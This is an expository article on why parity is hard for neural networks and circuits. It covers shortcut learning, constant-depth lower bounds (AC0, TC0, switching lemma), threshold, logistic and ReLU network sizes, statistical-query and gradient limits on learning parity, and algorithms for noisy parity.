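During a very short period at the start of training, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially and overtake the other weights. Once the network confidently classifies the examples that agree with the shortcut, those examples produce almost no error signal. The exceptions still produce one, but they are too few to make the XOR weights grow in the time available.

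LaBonte and Muthukumar observed these stages in a simulation with 100 inputs, ten hidden units, batches of 5,000 and exceptions in 10% of the examples. Their theorem doesn't apply if the share of exceptions stays constant as n grows. Preliminary experiments suggest that in that case the network eventually learns XOR, using a separate group of hidden units, but also keeps the shortcut.

The difference matters for methods that try to remove shortcuts from trained networks. *Just Train Twice*, a popular method, relies on networks learning shortcuts before the intended feature, as they do here. *Deep Feature Reweighting* assumes that the network has learned both the shortcut and the intended feature and only weights them badly in its last layer. That assumption fits the preliminary experiments, but under the theorem's conditions the network has learned hardly any XOR feature to reweight.

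## How large must a threshold network be to compute parity?

The designs described so far only set an upper limit on the size of the smallest threshold network that computes parity. For n inputs, one hidden layer of n threshold units is enough, and so is a chain of about log₂ n units. Proving that no smaller network works requires ruling out every choice of connections and weights. Minsky and Papert had no way to do this once the features were themselves threshold units.

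### Counting gates instead of inputs

Minsky and Papert's order limits how many inputs each feature may depend on, but not how many features there are. In circuit complexity, the study of how large a circuit a function needs, a gate (a single unit of the circuit) may read any number of inputs, and circuits are measured by their number of gates, number of wires and depth. In these terms, a Gamba perceptron is a threshold circuit of depth two.

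Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a claim about parity in general concerns a family of circuits, one for each n. A family has polynomial size if its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Two classes of functions matter most here:

- AC0 contains the functions that AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with constant depth and polynomial size, where AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs.
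- TC0 has the same limits on depth and size, but also allows threshold gates.

Constant depth means that the number of steps does not grow with the input length, provided all gates in a layer work at once. Parity is in TC0, since n + 1 threshold gates compute it at depth two, but it is not in AC0. Researchers also usually use TC0 as the point of comparison for what transformers can compute.

### Why parity is outside AC0

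A circuit in which a layer of ANDs feeds a single OR needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs to compute the parity of n inputs. Each AND reads some inputs or their negations, and any AND that can turn on must read all n. Otherwise, flipping an input that the AND ignores would change the parity but leave both the AND and the output on. Each of these ANDs therefore detects just one input pattern, so the circuit needs one for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns with odd parity.

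A third layer makes the circuit much smaller. We can split 100 inputs into ten groups of ten and combine the parities of the groups. Of the 1,024 combinations of group parities, 512 make the overall parity odd, so the output is an OR of 512 ANDs. Each group's parity, and its complement, is an AND of 512 ORs, and we can merge these ANDs into the ANDs above them, leaving three layers. The circuit has 10,753 gates, not counting negated inputs, compared with 2⁹⁹ + 1 at depth two. With n inputs and d layers, the same method reduces the size to roughly 2 to the power n^(1/(d−1)).

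This is still exponential, and no circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates of the same depth does much better. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1981 that constant-depth circuits for parity cannot have polynomial size, and Miklós Ajtai proved it independently in 1983. Johan Håstad showed in 1986 that a circuit of depth d needs at least 2 to the power c × n^(1/(d−1)) gates, where c is a positive constant that may depend on d. The grouping construction matches this bound up to the constant in the exponent.

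Furst, Saxe and Sipser introduced the method of random restriction, which fixes most of the inputs by coin flips and leaves the rest free. An AND with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0 and drops out, and an OR almost certainly receives a 1. Parity survives, because fixing some of its inputs leaves the parity of the others, or the complement of that parity. Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or not x₄) and (not x₅ or x₆).

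Suppose the coins give x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1, x₅ = 0 and x₆ = 1, and leave x₁ and x₃ free. The first and last brackets become 1 and the middle one becomes x₃, so the formula reduces to x₃. The parity of the six inputs becomes the complement of x₁ XOR x₃, which still depends on both free inputs, so the formula did not compute parity.

Proofs for deeper circuits use Håstad's switching lemma to remove one layer at a time. The lemma applies to an OR of ANDs that each read at most w inputs. When a random fraction σ < 1/5 of the inputs stays free and the rest are fixed, it bounds the chance that finding the output requires reading more than t of the free inputs one after another. Wesonga's *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) uses a version in which this chance is at most (10σw)ᵗ. For example, if w is 5 and one input in 100 stays free, the chance of needing more than ten is at most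 1 in 1,024.

A function that can be evaluated by reading only a few inputs can be written either as an OR of small ANDs or as an AND of small ORs. Switching from one form to the other makes its output gate the same type as the gates in the layer above, so the two layers can merge and the circuit has one fewer layer.

The exponent in Håstad's bound comes from counting the inputs that remain free. To keep the chance of failure small for all gates at once, w must be about the logarithm of the circuit's size, and each round can leave only about one input in w free. After d − 2 rounds, the circuit has two layers and about n/wᵈ⁻² free inputs. Each AND reads only about w inputs, but in a two-layer circuit for parity each AND must read all the free ones. So w is at least about n/wᵈ⁻², which means w is at least about n^(1/(d−1)), and the circuit's size is exponential in w.

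Wesonga wrote the whole argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and directed AI coding agents to do much of the implementation. The formal theorem has the right exponent, but its constants are not optimized. At depth three, it guarantees that a network needs at least 1,024 gates only once there are about 3.3 billion inputs.

### A proof from the output down

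Random restriction works from the inputs towards the output. Korten (2026), in *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths*, proved the same bound by starting at the output instead, using a two-player game. Alice receives a string with even parity and Bob one with odd parity, and they have to agree on a position where their strings differ.

A circuit for parity gives Alice and Bob a strategy for finding a bit on which their strings differ. The circuit outputs 1 on Bob's string and 0 on Alice's. If the output gate is an OR, Bob names one of its inputs that is 1 on his string, and that input must be 0 on Alice's. If that input comes from an AND gate, Alice names one of the AND's inputs that is 0 on her string. They continue this way down the circuit until they reach a single bit on which they differ. When every gate has at most 2ᵐ inputs, each message takes m bits, and a circuit of depth d needs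 at most d messages. So if no strategy with at most d messages of m bits each always succeeds, no such circuit exists.

Korten describes an adversary that keeps the players from succeeding. After each message, it keeps a large set of strings for each player, chosen so that checking a few random positions would rarely distinguish the two sets. Earlier proofs of this type only reached depth four. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model, independently found the first version that works for all depths. Korten then improved the bound, identified a lemma that would make it match Håstad's, and had the model prove the lemma with some guidance. The result was already known, but researchers hope to use the method to adapt ideas from circuits without negation, for which they have stronger techniques.

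For decades, parity had the best known constant-depth lower bound of any function computable in polynomial time, though many expected majority to be harder. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three*, by Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues (2026), reports that Lecomte and Ramakrishnan showed that every symmetric function (one that depends only on how many inputs are on), including majority, has circuits about as small as parity's at each depth. It also reports that OpenAI constructed an artificial function that needs larger circuits than parity at depth three, and that others extended this result to all depths.

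### Trading depth for threshold gates

Threshold circuits for parity also shrink quickly as layers are added. The binary-digit network described earlier finds one digit of s, the number of active inputs, per layer. Using larger digits reduces the number of layers needed.

A network can find the parity of 100 inputs from the last decimal digit of s, the number of inputs that are 1. Ten gates in the first layer test whether s is at least 10, 20, …, 100, so the number that fire is s/10, rounded down. Nine gates in the second layer read all the inputs, subtract 10 for each first-layer gate that fired, and test whether the remainder is at least 1, 2, …, 9. Because 10 is even, s and the remainder have the same parity, which the output gate finds by adding the nine results with alternating signs. This network has 20 gates at depth three, whereas the alternating-sign design has 101 at depth two.

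With d − 1 digits and d layers, the same idea takes about d × n^(1/(d−1)) gates. Kai-Yeung Siu, Vwani Roychowdhury and Thomas Kailath proved in the early 1990s that this is nearly the smallest possible number if the weights are no larger than a fixed power of n. In 1997, Russell Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved a weaker lower bound, about n^(1/(2(d−1))), without that condition. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reviews these results along with its own. The following comparison of gate counts for parity ignores constant and logarithmic factors (in the exponent, for AND, OR and NOT).

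| Depth | AND, OR and NOT | Threshold, polynomially bounded weights | Threshold, any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2ⁿ | n | at least n^(1/2) |
| 3 | 2^(n^(1/2)) | n^(1/2) | at least n^(1/4) |
| 4 | 2^(n^(1/3)) | n^(1/3) | at least n^(1/6) |

A depth-two threshold network needs on the order of √n hidden gates or more to compute parity, whatever the size of its weights, if its output gate has no direct connections to the inputs. The 2ⁿ inputs can be treated as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit. Parity changes along every edge, so at least one hidden gate must change along each edge. Otherwise the output gate would receive the same values at both ends and could not change. No threshold gate changes along more edges than a majority vote does, which for 100 inputs is about 8% of them, so a network for 100 inputs needs at least 13 hidden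 gates. This share falls in proportion to 1/√n, so the bound grows like √n.

A number of hidden gates close to this bound is enough if the network only has to be right on most inputs. With 100 random bits, s lies between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. Twenty hidden gates that test for at least 41, 42, …, 60 active inputs give the right parity throughout that range and about 98% of the time overall. Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan later proved that a threshold circuit of depth d with substantially fewer than n^(1/(2(d−1))) gates does hardly better than guessing.

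### Wires

Almost every gate in the decimal network reads all the inputs, which takes 1,999 wires, far fewer than the 10,100 in the alternating-sign design. Splitting the inputs into ten groups of ten reduces the number further. Ten small networks with 110 wires each compute the parities of the groups, and an eleventh of the same size computes the parity of their outputs. The combined network has depth four and 1,210 wires.

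Adding layers allows smaller groups and still fewer wires, but at any constant depth the number of wires must grow faster than n. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1+ε) wires to compute parity, regardless of the size of its weights. Here ε is positive for every d but shrinks exponentially as d grows.

Paturi and Saks had already proved that a depth-two threshold network with polynomially bounded weights needs about n²/log² n wires to compute parity, close to the n² that the simple designs use. Their proof uses rational functions, which are fractions P/Q of two polynomials. If P/Q has the right sign for parity on every input, so does the product P × Q. The product then has degree at least n by Minsky and Papert's theorem, so P or Q has degree at least n/2.

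A network with too few wires would give a rational function of degree below n/2, which is too low for parity. Let c be a cutoff on the number of inputs to a hidden gate. A gate with at most c inputs equals a polynomial of degree at most c. If the network has E wires, at most E/c hidden gates have more than c inputs, and each of these is very close to a rational function of degree about log² n. Adding fractions with different denominators adds their degrees, so the sum of all the hidden gates has degree about c + (E/c) × log² n. The best choice of c makes this about √E × log n. Since the degree must be at least n/2, E must be at least about n²/log² n.

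The weights matter in the approximation step. A rational function can approximate a sharp jump well over a limited range of scores, but very large weights greatly widen the range it must cover.

### Inner product modulo 2

Parity is an easy test for threshold circuits because it depends only on s, the number of inputs that are on. The inner product modulo 2 is a harder test because it also depends on which inputs are on. It takes two strings of n bits, counts the positions where both have a 1, and outputs the parity of that count. For 101 and 111, the count is 2 and the output is 0.

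The difference between parity and the inner product is largest when depth is unlimited. Parity then needs only about log₂ n threshold gates, but the inner product needs a number proportional to n, whatever the depth and weights.

In 1993, András Hajnal, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues proved that depth-two majority circuits, which are threshold circuits with polynomially bounded weights, need exponentially many gates to compute the inner product. The proof combines two facts, which can be illustrated with strings of 100 bits and weights restricted to 1, 0 or −1.

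The output gate's total is a whole number, and it is at least 1 higher for inputs whose answer is 1 than for inputs whose answer is 0. The average totals for the two kinds of input therefore differ by at least 1. By the discriminator lemma, which follows from this gap, at least one of the m hidden gates must fire at rates that differ by at least 1/m between the two kinds.

But a single gate of this kind barely distinguishes the two kinds of input. We can write the function as a table of 2²⁰⁰ entries, with a row for each first string and a column for each second string. Any two rows agree in exactly half the columns, so in any block of the table, made by choosing some rows and some columns, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most 2¹⁵⁰. A hidden gate adds a sum from the first string to a sum from the second. The sum from the first string takes at most 101 values, so the inputs on which the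 gate fires form at most 101 blocks. Its firing rates for the two kinds of input can therefore differ by only about 202/2⁵⁰, so the network needs more than five trillion hidden gates.

With one more layer, 201 gates are enough. A hundred of them compute the AND of each pair of bits, and the rest compute the parity of the results.

The same argument gives only a weak lower bound for parity. A gate that tests whether s is above n/2 fires at slightly different rates on inputs of odd and even parity. The difference is proportional to 1/√n, so the discriminator lemma shows only that parity needs about √n hidden gates.

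Exponential lower bounds for the inner product also hold if only one of the two layers has polynomially bounded weights. When both layers may have weights of any size, the lower bounds are much weaker for every explicit function studied. In 2016, Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams proved the first superlinear gate bound for that case, showing that some function computable in polynomial time needs about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bounds also hold at depth three if the output gate is a majority vote.

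For depth three, Kane and Williams used a function with two groups of inputs, one of which works like a program that selects how the function treats the other. Their proof first applies a random restriction, which fixes most of the inputs at random and makes most gates in the bottom layer constant. A gate's fixed inputs add up to a random total that typically varies by much more than the few free inputs can shift it, so they usually settle the gate's output. The remaining circuit is one of a fairly short list of small circuits, and some program makes the function nearly uncorrelated with all of them. Their gate bound is still the best for depth three, even when every weight is polynomially bounded. At depth two, a later method has raised the bound to about n^2.5.

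### What smooth units add

The threshold bounds depend on each threshold gate outputting only one bit. A logistic unit, the kind used in the 1986 networks, outputs a number between 0 and 1, which could carry a great deal of information if it had infinite precision. The fairest comparison therefore requires the network's weights to be polynomially bounded and its final outputs for the two answers to differ by at least some fixed power of 1/n.

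Under these conditions, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* shows that logistic networks of depth three can compute parity with about 3n wires. The network uses one unit to count, n units to read the count, and one to combine their outputs. Threshold circuits of any constant depth need more wires.

1. The first unit reads all n inputs with weight 1/n each, so its output is f(s/n), where f is the logistic function. On the range from 0 to 1 this curve is steep enough that neighbouring values of s give outputs at least 1/(6n) apart.
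2. Unit k in the middle layer reads only the first unit's output. It compares that output with f((k − ½)/n), the value halfway between k − 1 and k active inputs, and multiplies the difference by a weight of about 12n × ln(10n). Its own output is then within 1/(10n) of 1 if at least k inputs are on, and within 1/(10n) of 0 otherwise.
3. The last unit adds the middle outputs with alternating signs, as in the parity network with one hidden layer. The n small errors add up to at most 1/10, so the total is within 1/10 of the correct bit, and the final output is above 0.83 for odd parity and below 0.17 for even parity.

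With 100 inputs, the first unit outputs 0.6225 when 50 are on and 0.6248 when 51 are on. The middle unit for 51 multiplies the difference between the first unit's output and the midpoint of these two values by 8,290. It outputs less than 0.0001 when 50 inputs are on and more than 0.9999 when 51 are on.

The saving comes from the middle layer. In a threshold network, each of the n middle gates would have to read all the inputs to know the count, which takes n² wires. Here each gate needs only one wire, because it receives the count as a single number. That number has to be accurate to roughly 1/(12n), or about 0.001 for 100 inputs. The number of bits needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of n, so the result does not depend on infinite accuracy. The same construction works for every symmetric function, with only the signs in the last step changed.

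The extra layer is essential because at depth two, each hidden unit has to gather the count directly from the inputs. The paper proves that logistic networks of that depth need about n²/log² n wires for parity, as threshold networks do. The proof follows Paturi and Saks's, using a low-degree rational function to approximate the logistic curve.

Smooth units reduce the number of wires needed here, but some lower bounds still hold. A logistic network of depth d with substantially fewer than n^(1/(2(d−1))) units still computes parity hardly better than guessing. Kane and Williams's bounds for depth three also hold for logistic networks, although the proof needed major changes. The new proof approximates each logistic unit by a low-degree polynomial, because a random restriction does not make the unit constant. A unit in the next layer adds these polynomials, and the sum also has low degree,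 which keeps the number of possible circuits small.

Without limits on the weights or the output gap, logistic networks can also save gates. They compute the inner product modulo 2 with about √(n log n) units, fewer than any threshold circuit can. They do this by packing many bits into one number and multiplying. To find the inner product of 101 and 111, for example, read the first string and the reverse of the second as decimal numbers. Their product is 11,211, and its middle digit, 2, is the number of positions where both strings have a 1. A few logistic units can approximate the multiplication, and others can extract the required digit. The network needs huge weights and a depth that grows with n, so the result shows more about what exact real numbers allow than about what a physical network could do.

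### ReLU networks on binary inputs

A ReLU unit passes on the count s even more directly than a logistic unit, because ReLU(s) = s. Parity at depth three then takes about 3n wires, with middle units that compute ReLU(s − k) for different values of k. With more layers, the network can also fold the count by computing s − 2 × ReLU(s − c), which leaves s unchanged up to c and replaces it with 2c − s above c. The result always has the same parity as s. For up to 1,000 inputs, ten folds at c = 512, 256, …, 1 reduce s to its parity, 0 or 1. If 999 inputs are on, for example, the successive values are 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 7, 7, 1, 1 and 1.

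Folding is the standard example of how depth helps networks with real-valued inputs. When a network has one input between 0 and 1, each fold doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph of its output, so a deep network can produce far more pieces than a shallow one of similar size. Researchers had much weaker results about depth for binary inputs.

Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, proved a lower bound on network size that holds at every depth. The bound is for a function that assigns the square root of a different prime number to each of n inputs and multiplies the roots whose inputs are on. For two inputs, the possible outputs are 1, √2, √3 and √6. A ReLU network of depth n + 1 with a fixed number of units per layer can compute the product one factor at a time. If a network has d layers of width w, wᵈ must be at least proportional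 to 2ⁿ. With 100 inputs and ten layers, each layer needs on the order of 1,000 units.

The proof relies on counting paths through the network. On a binary input, each ReLU unit either passes its sum on or outputs 0. The final output is therefore a sum of products of weights, with one product for each path on which every unit is active. The input determines which products are included but doesn't change their values, so every output of a network with about wᵈ paths is a sum of some of the same wᵈ or so numbers. But none of the 2ⁿ square roots is a linear combination of the others with rational coefficients, so the network needs at least 2ⁿ such numbers.

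This bound depends entirely on exact output. Krishnan and Mossel note that a TC0 circuit can compute the first N digits of the same product with size polynomial in n and N. They also show why a similar theorem about yes-or-no outputs would be much harder to prove. For whole-number scores z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is a threshold gate, so ReLU networks can simulate any threshold circuit at about twice the depth. A function that requires ever deeper ReLU networks, with polynomial width and weights of reasonable precision, would therefore lie outside TC0.

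### What nobody has proved about TC0

A counting argument like the earlier one shows that almost all Boolean functions lie outside TC0, but no one has proved this for any explicit function in NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check). Nor has anyone proved that such a function requires more than polynomial size in depth-two threshold circuits with unrestricted weights, or in depth-three circuits even when the weights are polynomially bounded.

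Part of the difficulty is a barrier that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that a large share of all functions have, that no function with small circuits has, and that a fast test can detect from a function's full table of values. Such a test would distinguish random functions from those with small circuits. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions in TC0 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If those assumptions hold, no proof of this kind can show that a function lies outside TC0.

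Circuits without a depth limit are even harder to analyse. If each gate can compute any function of two inputs, n − 1 XOR gates compute parity. The best published lower bound for an explicit function in this model is about 3.1n gates, and a recent preprint raises it to 3.5n, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that no superlinear lower bound on general circuit size is known for any function in NP.

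In October 2026, an algorithm from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed when arguing that problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm, which also counts the solutions, runs in time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), up to a polynomial factor. The circuit bounds for parity and the inner product still hold because they do not assume the hypothesis. Many results about the running time of algorithms did assume it, but *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of those it examines hold in slightly weaker form under an older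 hypothesis from 1990.

The refutation also produced new circuit lower bounds, because a fast counting algorithm can be used to prove that some functions have no small circuits. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, use Williams's method, which takes a problem that a guessing machine can solve in time 2ⁿ but not in time 2^(n/2) and turns it into an enormous 3-SAT formula. If a small circuit could compute any requested bit of a solution to the formula, a guessing machine could guess that circuit and use the fast algorithm to count the conditions its solution violates. A count of zero would confirm the solution in less than 2^(n/2) time, which is impossible. The bits of the solution therefore form a function with no small circuit.

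OpenAI used this route to obtain a function of m inputs that needs at least a constant times m√(log m) two-input gates, for infinitely many m and with no limit on depth. Wu and Wang proved that the same bound holds if the circuit may also contain a limited number of gates that can each compute any symmetric function, such as majority. These functions belong to the class Eᴺᴾ, which allows exponential time and the use of a solver for NP problems, so the results do not give a superlinear bound for NP. They also leave TC0 open, because a bound only slightly above linear doesn't rule out polynomial-size circuits.

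## Why is parity hard to learn for networks that can compute it?

A small network can compute the parity of any chosen subset of its input bits, and a designer who knows the subset can set the weights by hand. A learner has to find the subset from random inputs, each labelled with the parity of those bits. If every label is correct, ordinary algebra does this quickly. If some labels are wrong at random, no known method is fast on large problems. Gradient training has trouble in both cases because it relies on averages over many examples, and these contain very little information about which bits are in the subset.

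### Correct labels give linear equations

Let sᵢ be 1 if input i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it does not. Each example is then a linear equation in these unknowns, in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three inputs, and the examples 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1,
s₂ + s₃ = 1,
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the label is the XOR of the first and third inputs.

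This method, Gaussian elimination, takes about n³ steps for n inputs, no matter how many of them count toward the parity. It also needs few examples. A wrong subset mislabels half of all possible examples, so it fits m random ones with probability 1/2ᵐ. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets, and the chance that at least one wrong subset fits 30 random examples is less than 1 in 1,000.

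The method needs enough memory to store up to n equations of n bits each. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples.

### Different parities are uncorrelated

From here on, inputs and labels are −1 or +1, so a parity is the product of the inputs in some set S. When we multiply the parities of two different sets, S and T, any input in both sets drops out, since its square is 1. This leaves the product of the inputs that belong to exactly one of the sets. There is at least one such input, and flipping it reverses the sign of the product, so the 2ⁿ input patterns fall into pairs that cancel. The product therefore averages 0 over all input patterns, so the two parities agree on exactly half of them.

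In the sparse parity problem, the label is the parity of an unknown set of k of the n inputs. A few dozen random examples can contain enough information to identify that set. With n = 20 and k = 3, there are 1,140 candidate sets, and 20 random examples rule out all the wrong ones with probability 99.9%. Even if a tenth of the labels are wrong, choosing the candidate that best fits 60 examples gives the right set more than 99% of the time.

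None of the 1,139 wrong candidates correlates with the label. Even the 51 that contain two of the three relevant inputs predict it no better than those that contain none. A learner that measures only each candidate's average performance therefore cannot tell when it is close, and would have to test about 570 candidates before finding the right one. A computer can do that easily. With 1,000 inputs of which ten matter, about 100 examples are still enough to identify the set, but there are 2.6 × 10²³ candidates.

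### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns turned this observation into a general limit in the 1990s. Instead of seeing individual examples, a statistical query learner specifies a property of labelled examples, such as "the first two inputs are equal and the label is +1". An oracle then returns the probability that an example has that property, with an error of up to τ, the tolerance. Averaging over about 1/τ² examples gives this accuracy. Kearns wanted a model of learning that tolerates noise, and any method that works with such queries can be adapted to data with random label errors.

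Parity defeats every learner of this type, however much computing it does between queries. Suppose a query asks for the average of some q(x, y) between −1 and 1, where x is the input and y the label. Since y takes only two values, we can write

q(x, y) = a(x) + y × b(x),

where a and b also lie between −1 and 1. The average of a does not depend on the target. The average of y × b(x) is the correlation between b and the target parity. Because the parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes, and the squares of b's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. So no more than 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with b larger than τ. For all the others the oracle may simply return the average of a, and the query then eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates.

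With ten relevant inputs among 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million candidates, so ruling out the wrong ones takes more than 10¹⁷ queries. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the bound for a fixed number k of relevant inputs among n as T/τ² ≥ c × nᵏ, where T is the number of queries, τ is the tolerance and c is a positive constant, so a learner can use fewer queries only if the answers are more precise.

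In 1994, Avrim Blum, Kearns and four colleagues extended the argument from parities to any class with many nearly uncorrelated functions. If the class contains d such functions, doing even slightly better than guessing requires at least ½d^(1/3) queries or a tolerance finer than the inverse of that number.

### The gradient barely depends on the target

A gradient averaged over all inputs consists of the answers to statistical queries, one for each weight. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much information such a gradient contains about which parity produced the labels. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units on the parity of a random subset of n inputs. The layer was large enough to represent every such parity, but accuracy fell as n grew. At around 30 inputs, the networks did no better than guessing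 after a reasonable training time.

Their theorem explains why. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the target. For squared error, the gradient is the average over inputs x of (p − h) times ∇p, the vector of the output's slopes with respect to the weights. Only the term h × ∇p depends on the target, and its average consists of the correlations between the target and each entry of ∇p. Summed over all candidate targets, the squares of these correlations are at most G², the average squared length of ∇p. With H equally likely candidates, the variance of the gradient across targets is therefore at most G²/H.

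For a random subset of 100 inputs, H is 2¹⁰⁰, and the gradient typically deviates from its mean by at most G/2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵ G, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. Making the network deeper or wider doesn't help unless it makes G enormous. For three relevant inputs among 20, the bound is G/34, which doesn't rule out learning.

The theorem assumes that the candidates are uncorrelated, that the network's output is differentiable in its weights, and that the loss is either the squared error or a classification loss of bounded slope. The target must also be unknown. If the learner knows in advance that the parity is taken over all the inputs, there is only one candidate and the bound is uninformative.

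In a related experiment, each example consisted of several pictures of a line, and the label was the parity of the lines' slopes. When there were many pictures per example, a network trained only on that label failed to make progress even after 20,000 iterations. A network that also received the slope of each line needed only 2,500 iterations.

### Why small batches can escape

Real training does not use exact averages. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, points out that the 2017 result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity. Their formal impossibility result assumes that each gradient has an arbitrary error, though the error can be far smaller than machine precision.

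A gradient computed from a single example can contain the whole example. Take a linear unit with all its weights at 0 and a constant input of 1. With squared error, its gradient is

−y × (1, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The first entry of the gradient on a single example gives the label, and dividing the other entries by it gives the n input bits. A little more than n such gradients contain all the equations that Gaussian elimination needs to find the parity. But if we average the gradient over all possible inputs, every entry becomes 0 whenever the parity depends on at least two bits.

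An ordinary network makes no good use of these equations, but one can design a network whose weights act as memory and whose updates carry out the steps of an algorithm. Abbe and other colleagues proved in 2021 that training such a network with small enough batches and precise enough arithmetic can imitate any learning algorithm that works from examples, including elimination. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the equivalence between gradient descent and statistical queries breaks down for small batches. With larger batches or coarser arithmetic, the query bounds apply again.

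This way around the query bounds requires a very particular architecture, so it is not evidence that standard networks will learn large parities. But it does mean that the bounds apply to learning from averages, and that a claim about "gradient descent" in general has to specify the batch size and precision.

### When some labels are wrong

Random label errors ruin elimination because each step adds equations together, and the errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability η, the XOR of s labels is correct with probability

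½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

With 100 inputs, Gaussian elimination typically combines about 50 examples to determine one unknown. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the result is right 50.0007% of the time.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a way to combine far fewer examples. They divide the n bits into a blocks of b bits each, collect about a × 2ᵇ examples, and group those with the same last block. Within each group, they add one example to each of the others and then discard it, which turns the last block of the remaining examples into zeros. Repeating this for every other block except the first leaves examples that are zero outside the first block. One of them will probably be 100…0, and its label indicates whether the first input counts toward the parity.

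Here is a case with six inputs in three blocks of two, using 0 and 1 again.

```
A        01 10 11        C        10 00 01
B        11 01 11        D        10 11 01
A + B    10 11 00        C + D    00 11 00

          A + B + C + D    10 00 00
```

The XOR of the four labels gives s₁, but with 10% noise it is correct about 70% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the answer reliable. Shifting the inputs gives the other unknowns.

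If the inputs are split into *a* blocks, each final vector is the sum of 2ᵃ⁻¹ examples. For 100 inputs in four blocks of 25, that is eight examples instead of about 50, and the sum of their labels is correct 58% of the time at 10% noise. Each attempt needs a supply of 134 million examples. Using more blocks reduces the number of examples needed but adds more noise, and the best balance gives a running time of 2^(O(n/log n)), compared with 2ⁿ for trying every subset.

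The gain is small, but it settled a theoretical question by showing that some problems are learnable from noisy data even though no learner can solve them from averages. If the hidden subset lies within the first log n × log log n inputs, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, while there are still too many uncorrelated candidates for a statistical query learner. Blum and colleagues also showed that if a learner cannot beat guessing on a class with ordinary queries, it still cannot do so with averages over groups of up to about log n examples.

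Research in 2026 has not made noisy parity easy, and cryptographers still rely on its difficulty. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty a foundational assumption for several kinds of encryption. They list as a central open question whether it follows from the worst-case hardness of problems. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not directly give a faster algorithm for noisy parity. Rewriting noisy parity as a 3-SAT formula and running the new 3-SAT algorithm would give a worse bound than 2^(O(n/log n)), because that algorithm's exponent shrinks more slowly relative to n than n/log n does.

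Researchers have made progress on versions of the problem with more structure, such as those where only k of the n inputs matter. Checking every possible set of k inputs takes C(n, k) steps. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* reports that earlier methods needed at least C(n, k/2) steps, which is 8 × 10¹² for ten relevant inputs among 1,000, and presents an algorithm that is faster when the noise is low.

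In another version, the hidden subset can be any size but each equation involves only k inputs. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies how many equations a fast algorithm needs to tell real labels from random ones. The algorithms look for small sets of equations in which every input appears an even number of times. The unknowns then cancel, so the XOR of the labels depends only on the noise and is usually 0 if the noise is low and the set is small. With five inputs per equation and an error rate of n^(−0.8), Bangachev's method reduces the number of equations needed from about n^1.8 to about n^1.6.

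### Networks do learn small sparse parities

For small k, the query bound nᵏ is manageable, and ordinary training comes close to it. Barak and colleagues trained networks on the parity of two, three or four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30, using new random examples at every step. Some networks had a hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU units. Others had polynomial units, a single unit with a wave-shaped response, or an output that multiplied several weighted sums. The batch size ranged from 1 to 1,024.

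With at least one learning rate, each of these combinations reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Smaller or less standard networks, including simplified transformers, needed batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. This power increased on larger problems, so the experiments do not show that the same growth rate continues indefinitely.

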